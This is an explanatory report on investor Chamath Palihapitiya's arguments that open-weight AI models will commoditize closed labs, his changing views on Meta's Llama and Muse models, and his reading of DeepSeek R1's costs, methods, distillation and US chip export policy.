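# Chamath Palihapitiya on open-source AI models, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek

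## Why does Palihapitiya expect open models to weaken the closed AI labs?

Chamath Palihapitiya, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, argues that AI models free for anyone to download will push down the price of AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models private and sell access, would then lose most of their power to charge. He was an early Facebook executive, left in 2011 to found the investment firm Social Capital, later co-founded the software company 8090, and co-hosts the podcast All-In. Mollman (2023), in *Chamath Palihapitiya says there’s a ‘reasonable case to make’*, describes him as the face of the boom and bust in SPACs, shell companies that list on a stock exchange and then take a private firm public by buying it. Axios (2026) reports that his opinions carry weight in the White House. His early investment in Groq, which makes chips for running AI models,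 bears directly on his argument.

### The terms

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that produces them. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and the developer pays for all of it before the model has any customers. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Sellers charge for inference by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. In November 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

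Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Strictly, an open-source model must also come with enough code and information about its training data for an outsider to study and rebuild it. Most AI models that people call open source don't meet that standard. Axios explains that Meta released the weights of its Llama models, but not all the data and code behind them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that in 2025, downloads of open-weight models with undisclosed training data overtook downloads of truly open-source models for the first time.

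Palihapitiya calls a model "open source" whether its developer releases only the weights or also discloses how it was made. The distinction matters little to his argument, because the pressure on prices comes from anyone being able to run the weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is one way for a developer with less money to catch up with a leader.

### The argument

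A closed lab recovers the cost of training by charging more for inference than inference costs to run. Once someone releases the weights of a comparable model, any company with suitable chips can host it. The hosts have no training costs to recover and all sell the same product, so competition pushes their price toward the cost of chips and electricity. The closed lab's customers can then get a comparable model at that price, so the lab can't charge much more. As models become a commodity, customers still spend money on AI, but the profit moves to the suppliers of chips and data centers, which every host needs, and to the businesses that build applications or own data nobody else has.

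Palihapitiya made this argument most strongly on All-In in February 2024, two months before Meta released Llama 3. He said open-source models would "basically crush the value of models to zero economically", even while their usefulness went "to infinity". The winners would be the "picks and shovels" providers and the owners of proprietary data. Summify's *E165*, a summary of an All-In episode that closely matches his statement, includes the underlying premise that models trained on the same public data have little to set them apart. On that view, a lasting advantage requires something other companies cannot simply copy, such as YouTube's archive.

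He has also compared AI with refrigeration. Whoever invented refrigeration made some money, but Coca-Cola made far more by using it to sell cold drinks everywhere. The comparison explains well why companies that build on AI could earn more than the labs. It is less useful for predicting whether the labs will weaken. Once a refrigerator kept drinks cold, Coca-Cola had little reason to pay extra every few months for a colder one, and much of the dispute is about whether AI customers will likewise find a model good enough.

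By 2026 the thesis had become Social Capital's house view. In his annual letter for the firm (2026), Palihapitiya wrote that "the model layer is commoditizing fast" and likened models to electricity, arguing that the durable advantage lies in what a company builds on top of them. Social Capital's *The AI Stack* (2026) divides the industry into six layers (infrastructure, chips, data, models, execution and applications) and puts the value at the two ends.

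But the details at both ends have changed. In 2024 he favored hardware that served tokens quickly. In the 2026 letter he argues that silicon itself is no longer the bottleneck and that the scarce assets are critical minerals, chemical processing, batteries and the machinery that moves robots. At the application end, he now warns that an AI model can replicate many software products in weeks, and he cites Duolingo's 67.5% fall from its mid-2025 peak to the end of that year. His firm therefore expects an application to survive only if it owns at least two of distribution, proprietary data and authority, which is a much narrower claim than that profit moves up to applications.

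### What he stood to gain

Social Capital invested $10 million in Groq in 2017 and $52.3 million in 2018, which gave it close to a third of the company at the time, according to Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Looks Set To Make A Windfall From Nvidia's Purchase* (2025). Palihapitiya sat on Groq's board until 2021. Part of Groq's business was hosting other developers' open models on its own chips, so in February 2024 he was forecasting large profits for the kind of company he partly owned.

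That stake has since mostly turned into cash. On December 24, 2025, Groq and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology and hire its chief executive and most of its staff, in a deal worth about $20 billion. Nvidia bought no shares, but Groq's shareholders are being paid much as if it had. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that most of them would receive per-share payments based on the $20 billion valuation, about 85% up front, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) complained to Nvidia that the deal looked like a way around antitrust review. Palihapitiya's own payout is hard to estimate because Groq raised about $3.3 billion in total, and later investors will have diluted his early one-third stake. He credits the deal with an "important inflection upwards" in his portfolio.

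He still has an interest in 8090, which shipped its main product, Software Factory, in February 2026. A business that builds on AI models gains when models get cheaper and when investors believe that the value lies in what is built on them. None of this makes him wrong. An investor who believed the thesis would buy these assets, and he bought into Groq years before the chatbot boom. But the $20 billion is evidence only for the half of the thesis about chips, and doesn't show whether closed models lose their value.

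### Prices and chip profits

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Social Capital estimates that running a model of the class of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, costs roughly 1,500 times less than it did six years earlier, an average fall of more than threefold a year. In Social Capital's *How should we think about AI in 2026?* (2026), Palihapitiya concludes that "intelligence is becoming free". The figure doesn't settle whether open models will weaken the closed labs, because those labs now sell the newest abilities rather than GPT-3-class models. Better chips and methods would also have made older abilities cheap without open competitors.

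Chip makers have done about as well as Palihapitiya said they would. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). But some of that money comes from the closed labs. One of his Social Capital essays, from September 2026, describes Anthropic committing $80 billion to rented computing in five days. If open models took the labs' value to zero, the chip makers would lose some of their largest sources of demand, at least until other buyers replaced them. His letter includes a similar warning from the 1990s, when Global Crossing and WorldCom bet on internet infrastructure, overbuilt and went bankrupt, while the platforms that owned the users collected the profits.

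### The closed labs' money

The main evidence against Palihapitiya's prediction is the labs' growth. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $10 billion by mid-2025. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and had 900 million weekly users, according to Social Capital's *All-In's Liquidity '26* (2026). *Liquidity '26* also reports a shift from cost-plus to value-based pricing, which sellers of a commodity cannot make.

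Anthropic sold about $81 billion of stock on November 19, 2026, and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The shares dipped below the offer price within a week. By December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). That share price implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

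Nearly three years after Palihapitiya forecast that models would be worth nothing, investors valued Anthropic, which sells them, above almost every other business, so his forecast has been wrong so far. He could reply that revenue is not profit and that a share price is a forecast. In his letter, he argues that 60 to 80% of the value of most technology companies rests on earnings too distant to predict, and that AI is making such estimates worthless. By that argument, Anthropic's valuation may be a mistake that investors have yet to correct.

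### Who uses open models, and who pays

The closest test of the pricing argument uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one interface and switch between them easily. Nagle and Yue combined its usage and price records with quality scores from benchmark tests and users' votes. Closed models handled 80% of the tokens on average and took over 95% of the revenue, at about six times the price of open ones. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and 23 cents for open ones, a ratio of about eight. Nagle and Yue's study is the source of the claim that open models have about 20% of usage and 4% of revenue.

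Open models' 4% share of spending follows from their having a fifth of the tokens at a sixth of the price, and Palihapitiya never said they would earn much. Closed models' 80% share of tokens is a bigger problem for his argument. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones at release and usually caught up within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year before. Yet customers who could easily have switched kept paying several times more for closed models, and some paid more for a model that scored worse. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving only those customers to better and cheaper open models would cut average prices by over 70% and save buyers about $24.8 billion a year across the whole market.

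OpenRouter carries just under 1% of that market, so the extrapolation starts from a small sample. The data exclude chatbot subscriptions, where closed labs are strong, and models that companies run on their own machines, where open models are strong. Nagle, who is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, told Eastwood that OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to try open models.

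The shares have since changed considerably. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz reports a later OpenRouter snapshot in which open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens. This is the best single figure for Palihapitiya's side, but it measures tokens rather than revenue. If the sixfold price gap still held, closed models would earn nearly three quarters of the revenue from less than a third of the use. That would fit *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, which found that closed models take the high-value tasks and open models the high-volume, cheaper ones. *State of AI* also found only a weak relation between a model's price and how much people use it, which is unusual for a commodity.

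### Why buyers still pay

Companies have some ordinary business reasons to stay with closed models. Switching means reworking and retesting software built around the old model, and a company's regulators and security staff may accept a closed supplier more readily. Some buyers are also put off because several of the best open models are Chinese. Others wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data, when they could run it on their own servers. Nagle and Yue could not separate these motives. If misunderstandings are the main obstacle, they should fade and Palihapitiya's thesis is merely early, but the work of switching may continue to deter companies.

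The other possibility is that closed models are better in ways the scores don't measure, and his premise of similar quality looks weaker than it did in 2025. Tunguz (2026) tracked the best open and closed models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from users' votes, and found that they stayed roughly level for nearly a year after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, before the closed labs pulled ahead in 2026. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* adds that many of the closed labs' gains do not show up on public benchmarks. Copying closed models is also getting harder. Distillation used to need only a model's answers, but the valuable part of a coding agent is now the training environments and prompts behind it, which a lab can hide.

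Distillation raises a further problem for the thesis. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if open developers do depend on it, they are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". If open models destroyed the closed labs' income, they would also destroy the source they learn from, unless someone else, perhaps the Chinese state, paid for the frontier work. The closed labs' income may therefore stop falling well before it reaches zero.

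Interconnects describes one such stopping point, in which the few leading labs become an oligopoly like today's cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic would each be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion within five to ten years, and Anthropic's share price in early December 2026 already put its value in that range. Open models would create more value in total, but it would be spread thinly across many firms. Much of what Palihapitiya says about cheap, abundant AI could come true in this scenario without the labs losing their profits.

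He could still say that the collapse is coming. He predicted it would happen over time, without giving a year or a level of revenue or profit margin that would count against his prediction, so no result the labs report can prove him wrong.

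## What has he said about Meta's Llama?

Llama is the family of open-weight models that Meta, Facebook's parent company, first released in 2023. In April 2024 Palihapitiya praised Meta for giving the models away. By June 2026 he was saying the company had "profoundly failed" in AI, though he still wanted an American lab to do what Meta had tried to do with Llama.

### The prediction about Google

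The All-In episode of April 26, 2024 replayed an older clip in which Palihapitiya predicted that Google would open its models to protect search. Google makes most of its money from ads next to search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could take those searches away. If Google gave away a model as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI would find it harder to charge for its own and would have less money to compete with search.

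Google had released some small open-weight models, called Gemma, that February, but it kept its best models, Gemini, closed. Meta did what he had expected Google to do. His reasoning arguably suited Meta better, because Google sells access to its models through its cloud business and would have been undercutting itself, while Meta had no such business at the time.

### "Scorched earth"

Meta had released Llama 3 eight days before the episode. It came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (or weights), and Meta was still training a third with more than 400 billion, according to Platformer's *How Meta is paving the way for synthetic social networks*. All-In (2024) called the discussion "Meta goes scorched earth in AI", a reference to the military practice of destroying whatever an enemy could live on.

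In Palihapitiya's view, Meta was destroying the revenue of the labs that sell models. Meta earns its money from apps and advertising, so it could give a model away without losing sales. Each developer who used Llama was one fewer customer for OpenAI, which would then have less to spend on its next model. Meta could also use Llama to improve its own apps and advertising. He called this the "perfect play".

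Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave much the same account that July, when Meta released the largest Llama 3 model. He wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue. Llama's license also fits this account, since almost anyone could use the model for free, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta's permission.

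Shareholders were less enthusiastic. Meta's stock had fallen about 10% the day before the episode, despite good earnings, after the company said it would spend more on AI. A free model brings in no money directly, so the advertising business has to pay for each new, more expensive generation, and investors have to accept the spending.

Palihapitiya also had a financial reason to like Llama. Social Capital had invested in Groq, a chip company that needed good open models to host, and Meta was supplying them for free. The episode's references include a post by Groq announcing that it was running Llama 3 within 12 hours of the release.

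His co-host Jason Calacanis, a startup investor, raised a simpler explanation: companies open their technology when they are behind. A leader keeps its model private because it can charge for it, while a company in third or fourth place gives up little revenue by releasing its model and may win over developers who would otherwise ignore it. Platformer also listed competitive pressure among Meta's motives, along with courting developers and recruiting engineers.

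Both explanations fitted Meta in April 2024, when it was rich from advertising and behind OpenAI. Palihapitiya's implies that if Meta caught up, it would keep giving away its best models because its income would still come from advertising, while Calacanis's implies that it would stop once it had something it could sell.

### What he asked of the next Llama

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivaled OpenAI's at a much lower reported cost. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's model could outperform even the next Llama.

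On All-In on January 31, Palihapitiya said that the next Llama had to beat both R1 and Google's Gemini because the United States needed an open "counterweight" to China. He wanted Meta to "embrace and extend" DeepSeek's methods, a phrase used at Microsoft in the 1990s for adopting a standard others had set and then building on it. Meta could do this because DeepSeek had published a detailed account of its work.

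Competing with DeepSeek was harder for Meta than competing with OpenAI, which he had praised it for in 2024. Llama only had to be good enough for some OpenAI customers to stop paying. DeepSeek was giving its model away too, so Meta couldn't undercut it on price and would have to build something better.

### Llama 4 and the turn to closed models

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. They were the first Llama models to use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek also used this design, so Meta adopted at least one of the methods Palihapitiya wanted it to embrace, whether or not DeepSeek was the reason.

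The models still fell short of his target. Meta said Maverick matched DeepSeek's V3, which lacks R1's extended reasoning, and beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Its announcement did not show Maverick beating R1 or the best Gemini model.

Meta also lost some credibility over the launch. Maverick appeared in second place on Chatbot Arena, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download later ranked around 32nd. Meta had also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which it never released. Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Llama "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley".

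Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the AI division. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead what became Meta Superintelligence Labs. The next month Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

Meta announced the new lab's first model, which was closed, in *Introducing Muse Spark* on April 8, 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* that by July Meta was offering developers a paid tier for the updated version. That changed the economics Palihapitiya had described, because releasing the weights of its best model would now mean Meta was competing with its own paid service.

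### "Completely fumbled"

Palihapitiya made his harshest criticism of Meta in June 2026, when he told Dan Primack of Axios that the company had "completely fumbled" a huge opportunity to lead in AI. He said that when ChatGPT set off the chatbot boom, Meta had the users and distribution to put AI products in front of an enormous audience immediately, and that it also had the chance to become the champion of open-weight AI.

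He described the market as having three winning positions. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first with closed American models. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals hold the second with cheaper open-weight models. The third was for an American lab known for open models, and he thinks Meta could have defined it. The Next Web's *Chamath Palihapitiya* (2026), an account of the same interview, also reports that he believes Meta now leans toward proprietary models.

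Palihapitiya credited Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, with recognizing the moment better and building the infrastructure and ecosystem around open-weight AI. Nvidia has an even simpler reason than Meta to want free models, because people need chips to run them. Palihapitiya had also profited from Nvidia's deal with Groq six months earlier.

Primack reminded Palihapitiya that in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, he had called Meta well positioned in AI because it knew so much about its users, and asked how the company had then fallen behind. Palihapitiya declined to speculate, saying he didn't know enough about its internal dynamics.

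That is a fair answer from someone who left Facebook in 2011, but it doesn't explain the failure he alleges. Meta still had its users and its knowledge of them in 2026. If it failed anyway, those advantages mattered less than he thought in 2022, or at least couldn't make up for a weak model.

His account of the third pillar is also hard to reconcile with the record. He said Meta could have had the position if it had leaned into being an open American lab, but Meta did that for more than two years, releasing four generations of Llama and, as Axios notes, helping to make open-weight models popular. A more accurate complaint would be that Meta held the position and lost it when Llama 4 disappointed and the next models were closed.

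The three pillars, as both outlets report them, awkwardly omit Google, which has an advertising business and an audience on Meta's scale. Palihapitiya once expected Google to open its models, but it kept its best ones closed and still did better than Meta. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the rivals that Meta has struggled to keep up with.

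### Grok and Meta's partial return

In July 2026 Palihapitiya proposed that Elon Musk open Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI (unrelated to Groq). SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet, so it could afford to give a model away and take the place Meta had left. Palihapitiya had admired the same logic in Meta.

Musk's xAI has released model weights before, for Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. But xAI was already selling Grok 4 by the second release, and the Grok 2.5 license forbids using it to train other models. To fill the vacant pillar, Musk would have to give away a current model that xAI could still charge for.

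Meta started releasing weights again soon afterward. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, the same day, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer and has a permissive license. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, a stronger model, in September, it would not say whether it planned to open the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

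Meta followed with a much larger release on October 15. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token, built for coding and for long tasks it carries out on its own. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta seems to be bidding for the position Palihapitiya had called vacant four months earlier, though it claims the lead only among US models, which avoids a comparison with the Chinese open models.

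The offer comes with conditions, as Chen (2026) notes in the headline of *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. The license has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, but evidently not all, use the model for free. The weights are those of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), and Meta had launched version 1.3 six weeks before. Meta had also introduced a stronger model that same week, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

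### Strategy or execution?

Much of the evidence suggests that poor execution made Llama 4 weak. DeepSeek built a better open model with fewer resources, so openness can't have been the cause. Zuckerberg responded by bringing in new leaders and researchers, which suggests that he blamed the people and the organization. A defender of the "perfect play" could add that Meta never really tested it. The plan required a free model about as good as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic were selling, and Llama 4 was well short of that.

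Zuckerberg offers another explanation in his August essay. He says foreign labs have an advantage in open models because American labs face more restrictions on training data, and he objects to efforts to restrict distillation. This may help explain why Meta fell behind DeepSeek, but it is a much less convincing explanation for why Meta fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also American labs. Zuckerberg was also asking the government to loosen the rules when he wrote the essay.

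But the strategy has problems that better engineering at Meta would not have solved. It was supposed to deprive the closed labs of revenue. For nearly a year after R1, other companies' open models roughly kept pace with the closed ones, yet the closed labs' revenue kept growing. A stronger Llama would have added to the pressure on them, but it's hard to see why it would have succeeded where comparable free models had not.

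The other promised benefit was a stronger business for Meta, and most of that never depended on openness. Meta can use a model to rank posts, sell advertisements and answer users' questions whether or not anyone else has the weights. Releasing them brings Meta outside improvements, goodwill and some influence over the tools that developers use. These benefits probably don't justify giving away a leading model that cost billions of dollars to build.

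Zuckerberg now makes a similar argument. He writes in his essay that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this will hold back its newest model and release an older one, as Meta did in October.

Calacanis's explanation, that companies open their technology when they are behind, has held up better than Palihapitiya's, but it doesn't fit perfectly. In August 2026 Chan still described Meta as struggling to keep up with its closed rivals, yet two months later Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, to itself. If being behind were the whole explanation, Meta would have released that model as well.

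The recent releases by Meta and xAI fit a narrower rule: the companies open the models they no longer expect to earn much from. If that continues, an American open lab funded by an advertising or rocket business would usually give away models that its owner had already replaced. That would lower the price of older capabilities but leave OpenAI and Anthropic free to charge for the newest ones.

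## What did he say DeepSeek's R1 meant for costs, competition and chips?

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released it on January 20, 2025, under a license that allows commercial use. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for high-school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. R1 also cost about 96% less to use than o1, according to Every's *The Fallout From DeepSeek*.

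On Monday, January 27, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The drop wiped out almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in stock market history. Investors feared that if a Chinese lab could match OpenAI with so few chips, AI companies would need fewer from Nvidia.

Palihapitiya noticed DeepSeek before most investors did. Benzinga's Korean edition reproduces a post from December 29, 2024, in which he described V3, the model DeepSeek later turned into R1. He gave his views on R1 itself in an X post in late January and then on the January 31 episode of All-In.

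### The $6 million figure

On All-In's *DeepSeek Panic, US vs China, OpenAI $40B?, and Doge Delivers*, Jason Calacanis introduced R1 as a model that DeepSeek claimed to have trained for $6 million on 2,000 chips. The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's V3 paper. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of use of Nvidia's H800 chips, priced them at $2 an hour and got about $5.6 million. The company said in the paper that this left out earlier research and experiments. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to a paper DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025.

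Palihapitiya called the outside estimates speculation and said everyone making them had an incentive. An analyst who is bullish on Nvidia wants cheap training to be impossible, while someone who makes an alternative to Nvidia's chips wants it to be possible. Palihapitiya had the second incentive himself, as a shareholder in the chipmaker Groq.

David Sacks, a co-host who had just become the White House adviser on AI, said the $6 million covered a single final training run. He said American labs were spending tens of millions of dollars on theirs, not the billion that some commentators cited in comparisons. He also cited the chip analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. A cluster of that size would cost more than $1 billion.

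Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee likewise objected that the figure omitted hundreds of earlier experiments. According to CSET's *Worth Knowing*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". DeepSeek's final run was therefore probably several times cheaper than an American equivalent, an impressive saving but much smaller than the hundredfold one that frightened investors. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) argued that V3 was "not a unique breakthrough" and fitted the rate at which costs were already falling.

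"Speculation" was too dismissive. DeepSeek had published the type of chips it used, how many hours they ran and a detailed account of its methods, so other engineers could test whether the number was plausible. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, made this point as a guest on the episode.

### Did scarcity force the inventions?

Palihapitiya was more interested in DeepSeek's methods. He said necessity had been "the mother of invention" because a shortage of chips led DeepSeek to find techniques that rich American labs had never needed to look for. His examples were a training algorithm called GRPO and a programming language called PTX.

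GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It is hard to judge how much credit an attempt deserves, since a right answer to an easy question means little. PPO, the method OpenAI researchers published in 2017, uses a second model, the value model, to predict the score the main model is likely to get. The "advantage" of an answer is roughly its actual score minus that prediction. But the value model also has to be trained, and it is often as large as the main one, so it takes up a lot of memory.

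GRPO does without the value model. The main model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average takes the place of the prediction:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and a wrong answer's is (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, while limiting how far the model can shift in one step. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

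DeepSeek applied the method to V3 using rewards that a computer could check, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. Palihapitiya was also right that GRPO saves memory.

He wrongly said DeepSeek invented GRPO while working out how to train a reasoning model like R1. DeepSeek had published it in February 2024, in a paper on a much smaller mathematics model. The West also had alternatives to PPO. Stanford researchers published a popular one in 2023, and a team at the Canadian company Cohere showed in early 2024 that simpler methods without a value model could beat PPO. After R1 came out, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. American labs had apparently already had some of these ideas and kept them private.

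Most programmers write for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which Palihapitiya considers the company's strongest protection against competitors. He said DeepSeek had "worked totally around CUDA" by using PTX. But PTX is also Nvidia's language, and CUDA code is translated into it before running on the chip. DeepSeek wrote some of its communication routines in PTX to get more out of Nvidia's hardware, which made it more dependent on Nvidia. Patel adds in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that DeepSeek shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that the model is hard to run on Google's rival chips, called TPUs.

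Even so, PTX is better evidence than GRPO for his point about scarcity. Allen explains that Nvidia designed the H800, a weakened version of its H100, to comply with the American export controls of October 2022. Those rules limited how fast chips could exchange data, and DeepSeek had to spread V3's training across 2,048 H800s. It therefore had a strong reason to write faster communication code by hand, and much more to gain from doing so than an American lab with unrestricted chips.

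### Lavish funding and the closed labs

Palihapitiya concluded that investors should give AI startups less money. He suggested that $2 million might produce more DeepSeek-like inventions than $200 million. According to Benzinga, he had also complained in his X post that the United States was rushing into expensive, showy projects when it should have been solving problems more cleverly.

DeepSeek is a poor example for this argument because it had a hedge fund behind it and probably more than $1 billion of chips, while a startup with $2 million would be short of both money and chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

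By 2026 Palihapitiya was worried about a shortage of computing power. Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Calls AI Compute A ‘Five-Alarm Fire’* reports his warning that the leading labs' revenue could stall because of "the Friendster effect". Friendster, an early social network, lost to MySpace and Facebook after it failed to keep its site running. The warning doesn't strictly contradict his 2025 advice to spend sparingly, since a lab can waste chips on research and still have too few for its customers. But a lab that had followed that advice would have faced a worse shortage in 2026.

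Every also quotes him as predicting that, after R1, closed labs would have to keep their best models secret and sell to enterprises, or else build "some incredible consumer app". That prediction has held up better than his 2024 forecast that models would be worth nothing. Anthropic has built its business mainly on selling to companies, while OpenAI has ChatGPT, which he called the next killer app. Both labs also kept selling developers access to their models at prices well above R1's.

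Sacks doubted that R1 had ended the advantage of having the newest model. R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier, but OpenAI had already moved on to o3. Google updated its reasoning model the day after R1 came out, and the new version beat R1 on most benchmarks, according to Every. R1 showed that a follower could quickly catch up with a recent model, but the closed labs' later revenue supports Sacks's view that customers would still pay for the newest models.

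Palihapitiya recommended that new companies build a "shim", a layer of software that lets them swap one model for another without rewriting everything else. This is sensible whichever side wins, since the best model changes every few months. It would also strengthen his price argument by removing one reason customers stay with a closed lab.

### Distillation and identity checks

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' outputs for training. Palihapitiya agreed that there was "clearly distillation happening", but the evidence he showed was weak. It was a video clip in which DeepSeek's chatbot started to name China as a state that rewrites its records, as in Orwell's *1984*, and then deleted the answer. Palihapitiya took this as proof that DeepSeek had distilled another model. But the deletion looks like a censorship filter checking text after the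 model has written it, which has no bearing on where the training data came from. He also asked how Microsoft, whose cloud runs OpenAI's models, could have let the distillation happen.

Sacks had better evidence. When users asked V3 what it was, five of its eight responses identified it as ChatGPT, though he acknowledged that DeepSeek could have picked this up from ChatGPT text on the public web. He also found it suspicious that DeepSeek was vague about the 800,000 samples it used to train R1, but DeepSeek explained in its paper that an earlier version of R1 had generated about 600,000 of them and that the other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing.

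In 2025 DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that V3's web data included AI-written text. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have collected it. V3 probably learned something from ChatGPT's output, but the method that made R1 a strong reasoner seems to have been DeepSeek's own.

Palihapitiya sympathized with OpenAI and said labs had to lock down access to their models. But he warned against making customers prove their identity, as banks do. Anyone can rent cloud computing with a credit card, and he thought identity checks would make innovation "go much slower".

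It's hard to have both, because a lab that doesn't know its customers has to look for suspicious patterns of use, and a distiller can spread its requests over many accounts. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations for government ID before they could use some of its advanced models. OpenAI's business kept growing quickly, so the checks can't have put off many customers. But he was mainly worried about a government mandate, which would also apply to small companies that can't afford to lose any customers.

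### Which chips to export

R1 came out a week after the US Commerce Department published new rules on the worldwide spread of AI chips (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025, *Silent Saboteurs*). Hotham (2025) reported in *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs* that the existing controls might have accidentally helped DeepSeek, which is close to Palihapitiya's view that scarcity made the company inventive.

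He proposed that Washington keep restricting the chips used for training but export those used for inference. He compared this to uranium, which countries sell as reactor fuel but guard closely at weapons grade. He also wanted the United States to work urgently with its Middle Eastern allies to build inference capacity around the world. He disclosed his stake in Groq when he said this. The stake is relevant because Groq made inference chips, while Nvidia dominated training. In February 2025 Groq announced a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia.

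Reasoning models make it hard to draw his line between training and inference. Producing each of the four answers in the GRPO example takes inference, and a lab training a model like R1 has to generate millions of such answers, so a chip that is good at inference also helps with training. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under the tighter rules of 2023, is relatively weak at training but strong at inference, and Patel estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had 30,000 of them. Palihapitiya's rule would seem to permit the H20, which Amodei wanted banned.

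Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson from R1. He argued that labs spend the savings from cheaper training on building better models, so the number of chips a country has still matters. The United States might keep its lead if China couldn't get millions of chips, but if the two were equal in AI, China could put more talent and money into military uses and might pull ahead. Every notes that R1 competed directly with Anthropic, which relied mainly on selling access to its models.

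Later evidence partly supports both positions. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The controls were evidently an obstacle to training, as Amodei said. But if China could already make usable inference chips, the United States had less to gain by withholding its own, which helps Palihapitiya's case.

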